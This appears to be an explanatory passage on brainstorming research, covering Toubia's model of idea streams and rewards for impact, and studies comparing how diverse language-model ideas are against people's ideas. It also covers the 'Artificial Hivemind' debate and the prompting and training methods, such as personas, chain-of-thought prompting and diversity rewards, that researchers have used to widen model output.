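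Toubia's model helps explain when depth is worthwhile. It assumes that ideas build on each other in streams and each new idea in a stream usually adds less than the one before. Suppose *n* ideas in a stream are together worth *n*^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second idea adds 0.41 and the fourth adds 0.27, so it is soon better to start a new stream. If α is 1, every idea adds as much as the first. Toubia expects a low α for puzzles, where one solution leaves little to build on, and a higher α for open-ended problems such as improving a service.

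A high α also makes it more useful to test uncertain approaches, because someone who finds a good one can keep using it. In Toubia's example, where α is 1, a familiar approach produces an idea 61 percent of the time. An uncertain one seems to have a 60 percent chance, but a success would raise that estimate to 67 percent and a failure would lower it to 50 percent. A person who uses the familiar approach for two tries expects 1.22 ideas. A person who tries the uncertain approach first, and switches to the familiar one if it fails, expects 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.61, or about 1.25.

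### How rewards affect exploration

When one person in a group tries an uncertain approach, everyone benefits from what they learn, but only that person gives up a try at the familiar one. Suppose two partners each have two tries, and the familiar approach works 63 percent of the time instead of 61. If one partner tries the uncertain approach, their own expected number of ideas falls from 1.260 to 1.252, but the other's rises to 1.282. The pair can expect more ideas in total, but neither partner will explore if each is paid only for their own ideas.

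Toubia therefore proposed paying people partly for their impact on the group, and tested rewards for impact in March 2003, early in the Iraq war. Over several days, 78 people used a website to suggest how to increase the impact of the UN Security Council. Some received a flat $10, some $3 for each idea, and some $1 or $2 whenever someone built on one of their ideas. Three graduate students in political science rated the results.

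| | Flat payment | Paid per idea | Paid for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique ideas per person | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Outstanding ideas | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Novelty | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Breadth | 3.2 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Depth | 3.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Paying people for the impact of their ideas produced twice as many ideas as paying them for each idea. It also produced nearly twice as many outstanding ideas, but their share of the total was about the same, so the improvement came from quantity. The ratings of breadth, depth and novelty are less certain because there were only three sessions for each type of payment.

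Among those ratings, depth improved most when people were paid for impact rather than per idea, as one would expect when they earn money only if others build on their suggestions. Breadth did not suffer, probably because people contributed enough ideas both to develop existing lines of thought and to start new ones. Two of the three judges also thought that ideas in a stream began to add less only after the first couple, so moving on after a single idea could leave a promising line of thought undeveloped.

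## Do language models produce a narrower range of ideas than people?

When a language model answers the same question in a hundred separate sessions, its ideas are usually less varied than those of a hundred people who answer it once each. Researchers have found this with several kinds of task. How much this matters is less clear, because in one careful comparison of product ideas, the model's narrower set also contained most of the best ones.

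### Two ways to measure diversity

Most studies use *embedding similarity*. A program called an encoder turns the text of each idea into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. The encoder that Terwiesch and colleagues used produces 512 numbers per idea, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. The similarity of two ideas with arrows *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

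similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The similarity between two ideas is 1 when the arrows representing them point the same way and close to 0 when the ideas have nothing in common. An adjustable book holder and a laptop riser have a high similarity because both are stands that make reading more comfortable, while a strap that ties a water bottle to a backpack has a low similarity to both. Researchers average the similarity over all pairs of ideas in a set, and a lower average means a more diverse set.

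Differences in wording can distort this measure. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people both suggested eating more fruit every day, but their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by a language model, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. People vary their wording more than models do, so embeddings can make people's ideas look more diverse than they are.

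Two sets with the same average similarity can also contain very different numbers of ideas. A set with 50 copies of one idea and 50 copies of a completely unrelated idea has an average similarity of about 0.5. So does a set of 100 different ideas in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

The alternative is to sort ideas into content categories and count how many categories the set covers. Deng and colleagues labelled each fitness product by health goal (9 categories), psychological need (9) and type of product (10). Portable dumbbells for travellers, for instance, count as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The scheme has 28 categories and 810 possible combinations (9 × 9 × 10).

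Counting combinations ignores differences within a category. An app that makes running feel like a chase and an app that scores people's dancing could both be labelled cardio, fun and software, and so count as one combination. A combination that appears once also adds as much to the count as one that appears a hundred times. The count also depends on who assigns the labels. Two language models that labelled the same ideas for Deng and colleagues agreed on 77 percent of the individual labels. If their disagreements on the three questions were independent, they would have put only about 45 percent of ideas in the same combination.

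### A narrower set with most of the best ideas

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 students on an MBA course produced several hundred ideas for physical products that could sell to college students for $50 or less. Terwiesch and colleagues picked 200 of these ideas at random. In 2023 they set the same task for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They collected 100 ideas using only the task description, and another 100 after adding six highly rated student ideas to the prompt as examples.

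College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea. The researchers converted the five possible answers, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", into values from 0 to 100 percent. A separate panel rated how novel each idea was compared with other products they had seen.

| | Students | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples |
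|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas in the overall top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity within the set | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4's product ideas were much more alike than the students', but they made up 35 of the 40 most popular ideas in the combined pool of 400.

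The main reason is that GPT-4's ideas were better on average and varied in quality about as much as the students' did. If purchase intent in each set followed a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of 10 points, the averages in the table would give GPT-4 about 32 of the top 40 ideas, close to the actual 35. The ratings also suggest that GPT-4's advantage was general rather than limited to the best ideas. Its median idea was about 6 points ahead of the students' median, and its lead at the 90th percentile was 8 points.

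The similarity was still risky because similar ideas tend to be good or bad together. GPT-4 mostly suggested practical products that this market happened to like. With a different market or question, the same narrow focus might have produced 200 ideas that nobody wanted.

Better writing doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's lead. When the researchers had a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, purchase intent rose by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. They acknowledge that MBA students may be unusually good at pitching, so GPT-4 might still have a writing advantage over other people.

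Writing style explains only a small part of the gap in similarity. After another model rewrote all 400 ideas in one neutral style, 80 percent of the gap remained for the ideas GPT-4 produced without examples and 90 percent for those it produced with them. The gap looks smaller on a two-dimensional map of the ideas divided into 35 squares, where the students' ideas fell in 20 squares and GPT-4's in 16. But the map is only a rough guide, because reducing 512 dimensions to two discards a lot of information.

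### What purchase intent may miss

The students' ideas were more novel, but many of the novel ones were unpopular. Terwiesch and colleagues split the ideas at the median of each rating.

| | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High purchase intent, high novelty | 48 | 48 |
| High purchase intent, low novelty | 30 | 74 |
| Low purchase intent, high novelty | 69 | 34 |

Students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were both popular and novel. The student ideas furthest from anything GPT-4 had suggested tended to score lower on purchase intent, so the areas GPT-4 missed were mostly ones that rated poorly.

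However, purchase intent may undervalue unusual ideas. An average rating favours products that everyone finds acceptable over products that a few people love. If a tenth of the raters would definitely buy a product and the rest definitely wouldn't, it scores 10 percent. A product that everyone "might or might not" buy scores 50 percent, although the first product could easily sell more. People may also find it hard to judge an unfamiliar product from a short paragraph.

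Some evidence points the other way. Purchase intent predicted the later sales of the Quirky products that Kornish and Ulrich studied, although Quirky had already rejected most ideas. GPT-4 also stayed ahead of the students when Terwiesch and colleagues converted the answers into much lower purchase probabilities. These were 7.6 percent for the students' ideas and 9.4 and 10.5 percent for GPT-4's two sets. Neither result shows whether a few of the strange student ideas could have become very successful products.

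### The gap in earlier studies

Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed ideas from three studies by other researchers to see whether the lower diversity was limited to student products. One of these studies collected problems in the circular economy, where firms reuse materials, and separately collected solutions.

| Task | Similarity of people's ideas | Similarity of ideas with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Circular economy, problems | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 |
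| Circular economy, solutions | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 |
| Consequences of unlikely events | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Unusual uses for objects | 0.172 | 0.190 |

Ideas that involved AI were more alike than ideas that didn't in every comparison, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was smallest for unusual uses, where 42 Dutch students were compared with GPT-3, an older model. The ranges for the circular economy cover six ways of using GPT-4, including some in which a person kept asking for a different answer.

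Two other ways of calculating diversity gave the same result in all 32 comparisons. This is limited confirmation because they also use embeddings, so differences in wording could affect all the measures.

People who use a model for help can also end up with the same ideas. In experiments published in 2024, Lee and Chung asked people to think of gifts, design toys from everyday objects or find new uses for household items. Each person submitted one idea, working with ChatGPT, a web search or no help. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues report in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* that raters judged the ideas from people with ChatGPT more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

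Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, went back to these ideas and compared them with one another. They found that ChatGPT narrowed the range of ideas across five experiments. In one task, which was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94 percent of the ideas from people with ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts, the Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports. According to HR Dive, nine people with ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while the ideas from people without ChatGPT were all unique.

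Terwiesch and colleagues cite a reply by Lee and Chung when they note that the original tasks concerned everyday life rather than management, and aimed to measure individual creativity rather than the diversity of a group's ideas. This limits how far the results apply to firms, but it doesn't explain why nine of the names were identical. Whether the overlap does harm depends on who uses the ideas. Someone buying a birthday present for a niece loses nothing if a stranger buys the same one, but a toy company that asks nine employees for one idea each ends up with only one if they all submit the same idea.

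### Different people start in different places

Deng and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a set of ideas might be narrow. Searchers may all start from the same place, or each may fixate on their own early ideas. They asked 99 people recruited online to propose ten fitness products each, one at a time. They then ran 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, keeping each session's earlier ideas in the conversation so the model had the same information as a person looking back at their own list.

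The researchers measured where searchers started by repeatedly picking ten people or ten sessions at random and looking only at their first ideas. They measured fixation by tracking how quickly each person or session reached new categories over ten ideas.

| | People | GPT-4o | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in all 990 ideas | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Combinations in all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 810 |
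| Categories in ten first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 28 |
| Combinations in ten first ideas | 9.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| New categories with each further idea | 1.02 | 1.02 | 3 |

People's ideas covered more than twice as many combinations as GPT-4o's. The difference appeared in the first ideas, before anyone could have fixated on an earlier one. After that, a typical GPT-4o session reached new categories exactly as fast as a typical person. By this measure, GPT-4o's range of ideas is narrower than a crowd's but no narrower than one person's.

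However, the fixation measure tracks how quickly each session moves into new categories, not whether different sessions move into the same ones. Ninety-nine sessions could each cover as many categories as a person does, while all going through nearly the same categories in nearly the same order.

Terwiesch and colleagues found further evidence that separate GPT-4o sessions start with similar ideas. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas. A sample of ideas from long lists scored 0.679, while ideas generated one per session scored 0.452.

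The result also doesn't depend on one way of measuring diversity. When a second model assigned the labels, the count was 224 combinations for people and 90 for GPT-4o. People were also well ahead on two measures based on embeddings. To compare the gaps, Deng and colleagues divided each one by how much its measure varied between random groups of ten. On this scale, the gap was between 5.0 and 6.8 for the three category measures, 4.6 for one embedding measure and 16.4 for the other. Embeddings can therefore exaggerate the gap between people and models, but don't always.

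### Why models might converge

Deng and colleagues suggest causes at three stages: when a model learns from text, when developers train it to suit human preferences, and when it writes an answer.

In the first stage, *pre-training*, the model learns one combined set of next-token probabilities from text by millions of people. Deng and colleagues argue that this removes the division of knowledge among people that makes a crowd diverse.

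Combining everyone's knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose 5 percent of people would start with a hiking app. A model that copied the population perfectly would do so in 5 percent of sessions, so 99 sessions would be about as varied as 99 people. Something must also make common answers more common than they are among people. The training text could do this if it contains mostly conventional product ideas. Later stages of training could do it too.

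*Preference training* is a likely culprit. Developers collect people's judgements of different answers, combine them into a single score, and train the model to produce answers that score well. In the standard method, a penalty stops the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. With the ideal balance between score and penalty, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β),

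where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model suggests a fitness tracker in 30 percent of sessions, and each of 14 other products in 5 percent. If the tracker's score is 0.2 higher than the others' and β is 0.1, its probability gets multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before everything is scaled back to 100 percent. The model will then suggest a tracker in 76 percent of sessions. The people who gave the ratings may have liked the tracker only slightly more, and none of them asked for less variety.

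Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that training a language model on human preferences made its answers less diverse than training it only to imitate good examples.

The last stage is *sampling*, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Sessions with the same prompt start from the same probabilities, so they tend to begin the same way. The first idea then influences the rest. If it is a device that tracks progress, later ideas are more likely to involve sensors and analytics.

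Users can make sampling more random by raising a setting called the *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. When Deng and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of combinations in 990 ideas rose only from 89 to 97. At 2.0 the text was often garbled. Choosing words more randomly evidently adds few new kinds of product.

These experiments compared finished models, so they can't show how much each stage contributed. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same model on the same question before and after each stage.

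### Are newer models more varied?

Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Categories in ten first ideas | Combinations in all ideas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 208 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 | 68 |

Any set of ideas covers at least three categories, one for each of the three questions. The first ideas from ten sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2, which means the sessions began with almost the same kind of product every time. Deng and colleagues conclude that the problem is growing as models advance, and suggest that this may be because developers emphasize reliability and following instructions. But Gemini's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's, so for first ideas the conclusion rests on GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The evidence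 is stronger for the full lists, where both newer models covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o.

Terwiesch and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with the student product task. They had each of several models generate 2,000 ideas in batches of 100, then compared random samples of 100 ideas.

| Source of ideas | Release date | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
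| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, no examples | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

All but one of the models did better than the original GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo closed about 90% of the gap between GPT-4 and the students. But OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, and o3-mini kept suggesting desk organisers. The choice of model therefore matters more than its release date.

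The two experiments also measured different things. Deng and colleagues measured first ideas, whereas Terwiesch and colleagues sampled from batches of 100, so nearly all of their ideas came from later in a list. A model that always began with the same product but varied the next 99 would do poorly on Deng and colleagues' measure and well on the other. Repetition may therefore be a bigger problem when a thousand customers each ask for one idea than when a firm asks for one long list.

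Models also give similar answers across a wider range of tasks. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models 81 tasks, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity in a university, in several hundred variations. They found that ideas remained similar across models, though they relied on embeddings and compared the models with one another rather than with people.

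### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known paper to argue that language models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers, which could narrow human creativity in the long run. To study this, the researchers collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

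In their most prominent example, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write a metaphor about time 50 times. They reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They found that answers from the same model to the same question usually had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different questions.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested these claims on answers from 15 newer models and on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models. They used a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to, and the claim about two clusters did not hold up. In the shared answers, 90.2 percent mentioned a river, 4.5 percent a thief and 3.3 percent weaving. In the new answers, 80.5 percent mentioned a river and 13.6 percent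 a weaver, which appeared less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the percentages can overlap.

This correction doesn't make the models look more creative, since one dominant metaphor with many rare alternatives is arguably less diverse than two equally common ones. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but point out that users might be able to bring out the rare alternatives with a different prompt. They also found that time was an extreme example. Of the 12 topics they had chosen in advance, including love, travel and food, it produced the least varied answers from individual models.

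The second objection is to the comparison with answers to different questions. A reply about a new religion and a reply about oxygen in the air will have little in common, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief. Pairs of such answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8. A high similarity score can therefore mean only that two answers address the same question in the same style.

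Some of the effect remains. Of all pairs of answers to the same question, 61.2 percent had a similarity above 0.8 in the original study, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Models that often repeat an idea would produce this extra similarity. But people repeat ideas too, so it doesn't show that models do so more often than people.

Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar problem with the evidence that different models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a question from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar and found that they came from about eight different models. The 50 answers would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people, so it's hard to say whether eight is high.

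The third claim was that developers need to change how they train models, because changing how models pick words had not solved the problem. But Jiang and colleagues had tried only one such method, *min-p sampling*, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that human ratings collected by its inventors show no gain in diversity. Since min-p may never have increased diversity, its failure is weak evidence that other sampling methods would fail. Jiang and colleagues also had no evidence that new training would help, while Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt raised diversity as measured by embeddings.

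Neither side has a set of human answers to the same questions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually does so may just be reflecting common human usage. The models would be much narrower than their users if only 20 percent of people also chose a river, but no narrower if 90 percent did.

The product experiments by Terwiesch and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues do include people, so they are better evidence of a gap, though only for the kinds of product they tested. Such comparisons are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but left out the results because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, but this would not catch someone using a phone. The students' ideas from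 2021 don't have this problem because they predate ChatGPT.

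## What widens the range of ideas a language model produces?

A language model tends to start separate sessions with the same few ideas, and within each session it keeps returning to what it has already written. Users can address the first problem by giving each session a different starting point, and the second by having the model compare its ideas before writing them out in full.

### Different starting points

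A *persona prompt* tells a model to answer as a described person. Deng and colleagues gave each of 99 GPT-4o sessions its own persona and asked for ten fitness products. In one version, they drew ordinary personas at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented profiles, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. In another, they used creative figures from the fitness industry, such as Chip Wilson of the yoga clothing company Lululemon.

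| | People | No persona | Creative personas | Ordinary personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations in all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 164 | 208 |
| Categories in ten first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| New categories with each further idea | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

With ordinary personas, GPT-4o covered as many combinations as people did. A persona changes the model's word probabilities from the first word on, so sessions with different personas start with different probabilities. Deng and colleagues suggest that personas of well-known founders work less well because texts often mention these founders together, so their names lead to similar ideas. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary and founder personas produced equally varied first ideas, so the advantage of ordinary personas may not last.

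Ordinary personas also increased fixation, as the last row shows. The persona description stays in the prompt throughout the session, so it influences the tenth idea as well as the first.

Terwiesch and colleagues tried a wider set of methods on their student product task. They used GPT-4o for everything except the pooled ideas. Higher scores again mean more diversity.

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
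| Students | 0.773 |
| Ideas pooled from four vendors' models | 0.763 |
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| Problems picked by people | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0.698 |
| Random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| Task description only | 0.679 |
| Repeated requests for bolder ideas | 0.575 |
| One idea per session | 0.452 |

The tests of personas, constraints and sonnets used 20 sessions of 100 ideas, with a different persona, constraint or sonnet in each prompt. One constraint, that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope, rules out most ordinary products. Sonnets may have helped so little because they don't rule out any. Unrelated text can still help with other tasks. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026), placing a random word or sentence before each of 100 questions led to more distinct answers.

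Odder personas did not reliably produce a wider range of ideas than ordinary ones. When Terwiesch and colleagues tried personas ranging from MBA students to Martians, the odder ones produced ideas that were further from the students' ideas but still similar to one another.

People can also supply the problems for a model to solve. For each of 100 student ideas, GPT-4o proposed ten other solutions to the same problem, and the researchers kept one at random. Much of the resulting variety came from the students, who had found 100 problems worth solving. A firm that keeps a file of customer complaints already has a similar list of problems.

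### Comparing ideas before expanding them

Both teams used *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the model drafts ideas as short titles, revises them to differ, and then writes them out. Deng and colleagues expected this to reduce fixation because short titles give the model less text to imitate in later ideas, and because the revision step pushes it away from its usual answers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the number of new categories per further idea from 1.02 to 1.35 without personas, and from 0.88 to 1.07 with ordinary personas.

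In a comparison of equal groups of 83 people or sessions, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's total from 85 combinations to 152. Adding ordinary personas raised it to 240, compared with 196 for people. Individual lists were broader without personas, but they overlapped so much that together they covered far fewer combinations. When a firm runs many sessions, varying their starting points therefore seems to matter more than how widely each session ranges.

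Part of the gain may come from writing the ideas together, since the model wrote all ten at once in the chain-of-thought sessions but one at a time in the others. When Deng and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting with one idea at a time, combining it with personas still did best, but its lead over personas alone was smaller.

A similar procedure did not help people. The 83 people who drafted and revised short ideas covered 184 combinations, slightly fewer than the 196 from people who didn't, and they showed about as much fixation. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to drop a line of thought on instruction. But the model had to make its ideas distinct from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from its first version. Someone could do that perfectly and still end up with ten ideas as similar to each other as the first ten were.

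The same distinction helps explain why asking for bolder ideas backfired. Terwiesch and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each of 100 ideas bolder, then to make each one bolder again. Diversity fell well below that of ordinary GPT-4o ideas, and many of the products became scented. Each request concerned a single idea, so nothing stopped the model from making the same "bold" change to many of them. Deng and colleagues also asked for bolder ideas, but their model could see ten titles at once and had to make them differ.

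### Separate sessions, several models and larger numbers

People often produce more ideas when they work alone, but separate sessions help a model only if their prompts differ. With identical prompts, separate sessions reduced the variety of ideas, because each session repeats the same likely openings without access to what the others wrote. If a model opens with a desk organiser 30 percent of the time, 100 sessions that each supply one idea will contain about 30 desk organisers. A model writing one long list can avoid the items already on it.

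Raising the temperature helped a little. GPT-4o's diversity rose from 0.618 at a temperature of 0 to 0.679 at 1, its default setting.

Pooling ideas from different models worked much better. Terwiesch and colleagues combined 25 ideas from each of four models, made by OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. The pool's diversity was 0.763, and its difference from the students' 0.773 could be chance. About a quarter of the pairs in the pool come from the same model. For the pool to reach 0.763, pairs from different models must average about 0.772, almost exactly the students' figure.

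Some of that difference may be in wording, since each vendor's models have their own style. The similar ideas that Carichon and colleagues found across models leaned heavily towards digital technology. The best model in the pool scored 0.756 on its own, so pooling may be most useful to a firm that doesn't know which model gives the most varied output.

Another option is to generate many more ideas. To measure coverage, Terwiesch and colleagues looked for the closest GPT-4o idea to each of 200 student ideas. The average similarity of the closest match was 0.45 with 100 GPT-4o ideas and 0.52 with 1,000, and it was still rising. But 0.52 is only moderately above 0.41, the average similarity between pairs of ideas from the original GPT-4 without examples.

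The student idea that was hardest to match barely got closer to any of the model's ideas. The most similar of 1,000 GPT-4o ideas had a similarity to it of 0.29, not much more than the 0.22 between two typical student ideas. Missing such ideas may not matter much on average, since the student ideas least similar to GPT-4's tended to be less popular.

### New ideas or new wording?

Users can also ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, using 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else.

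All five rewordings increased diversity as measured by embeddings. With the poet prompt, one model's answers to a question spread over the equivalent of about 29 dimensions instead of 17. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the labelled answers to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings.

The prompts did not clearly increase the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many equally common ideas would give the observed variety, and this figure rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance. The count is also uncertain because the model failed to label 39 to 45 percent of the reworded answers, up from 20 percent. The prompts made the favourite metaphor less dominant, but much of the measured gain may be in wording rather than ideas.

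Simple instructions seem to be enough. Carichon and colleagues compared 25 prompts, many based on designers' creativity methods. Short prompts that told the model to go beyond obvious answers or usual categories generally raised novelty more than step-by-step versions of those methods. The novelty scores also came from embeddings, without human ratings of usefulness.

### A procedure for 100 ideas

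These findings suggest the following procedure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but Deng and colleagues examined random groups of ten sessions with ten ideas each, which is close to the procedure's scale. In those groups of 100 ideas, GPT-4o covered 57 combinations with ordinary personas alone and 40 without personas, while people covered 59.

1. Draw 12 ordinary personas at random from a large, mixed collection and give each its own session. Add a different customer problem or design constraint to each prompt, and divide the sessions among models from several vendors.
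2. Ask each session for ten titles of a few words, without descriptions.
3. Have the model compare its ten titles and replace any that meet the same need in the same way as another. Ask for difference within the list, not just for bolder ideas.
4. Expand each title into a short paragraph. Keep the length and style uniform, so that screeners don't reward the writing.
5. Combine all 120 ideas, sort them by need and type of product, and remove repeats. If fewer than 100 remain, open new sessions with new personas.
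6. Hide the persona and model behind each idea, and have several potential customers rate the ideas independently.

The last step matters because a persona only varies the model's starting point. An idea written in the voice of a nurse is not evidence that nurses want the product.

### Does quality hold up?

The experiments behind this procedure don't answer that question. Deng and colleagues counted categories and left novelty, feasibility and usefulness to later research. Terwiesch and colleagues measured purchase intent for GPT-4's original ideas, but for the methods in the table above they reported only diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't determine whether their rewordings made the metaphors better or worse.

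A firm can use the best-of-*N* formula to estimate how much average quality it could give up for more varied ideas. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10, and a new prompt lowers the correlation between ideas from 0.5 to 0.3. The best of 100 ideas then rises from about 17.7 to 21.0 points above the mean. The prompt is worthwhile only if it lowers average quality by less than about 3 points, and poor screening would shrink that margin. GPT-4's ideas averaged 6 to 9 points higher in purchase intent than the students' ideas, so making them as varied as the students' would not be worthwhile if it also lowered their average purchase intent to the students' level.

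Some recent studies measure both diversity and quality. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite personas to make them less alike, then used these personas to find unusual uses for objects. Diversity was 79 percent higher than with a prompt without personas, and overall creativity, as rated by a model, was 14 percent higher. The suggested uses were valid 98.5 percent of the time, though a valid use isn't necessarily a good one.

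Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, adjusted a model's word choices as it wrote. Their system first collects 12 answers to find the model's usual response. It then makes words less likely if a smaller model would also favour them, or if they belong to phrases that recur in the 12 answers. Diversity rose by 85 to 167 percent. The system also has to block very improbable words, because the text became incoherent without its fluency controls. Sixteen regular AI users rated the altered texts as more useful and more coherent than ordinary output, and 11 said they would use the strong setting for several tasks, compared with 3 for the ordinary versions. These results are encouraging, but the group was small and the system used small models.

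*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a third study, found a modest loss of quality alongside greater diversity. Groups of models with personas wrote research proposals under five arrangements. A model acting as judge gave them average quality scores between 7.88 and 8.50 out of 10, while diversity varied far more. A varied arrangement had the lowest overall score, though the judge rated its proposals as significantly more workable. The paper treats the quality differences as minor, but the arrangement accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in scores, so the loss was fairly consistent.

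### Training that preserves variety

Prompts can only draw on the probabilities that training left in the model. Developers could avoid losing variety by skipping the later stages of training, but the results would be much worse. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), models won 26 to 48 percent of quality comparisons on news summaries before these stages. They won 83 to 95 percent afterwards, but their answers were less varied.

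*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate what a model writes about from how well it writes. The researchers added short tags for topic, setting and so on to the text the model first learned from. Later training taught it to write good answers for given tags, but did not train its choice of tags. Given a request, the finished model first picks tags, then writes to fit them.

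In a storytelling test, ordinary instruction training reduced the largest model's diversity score from 8.56 to 6.88, while the tagged version scored 8.30. The two versions did almost equally well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, the largest model had only 2.5 billion parameters, and developers must add the tags from the start. One of the sample stories is barely coherent, with a soaring crime rate followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

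Developers can also train a model to give answers as varied as people's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same survey question match. For three of their four models, answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After enough further training on human answers, all four models' answers matched about as often as people's. On programming tasks, some models began with more variety than people, and training moved them closer to the human level.

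They also prove that the gap between the two rates of coincidence can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from people's. A model that learns the human distribution closely must therefore produce about as much variety as people do. To use this for products, a developer would need a large stock of human ideas, and the model would learn to reproduce the poor ones too.

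A more direct method is to reward variety during training. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and each answer earns

reward = quality + *g* × (distance to the nearest other answer) − penalties.

Here *g* is zero unless the answer meets a quality threshold, so the model gains nothing from bad answers that are merely different. Comparing each answer with the one nearest to it prevents a single odd answer from making five near-copies look diverse. When the reward was for diversity alone, the quality of the varied answers collapsed. Even with the threshold, results for Qwen3-8B were mixed.

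| Task | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Open-ended questions, with reasoning first | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Hypotheses to explain data | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for future papers | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

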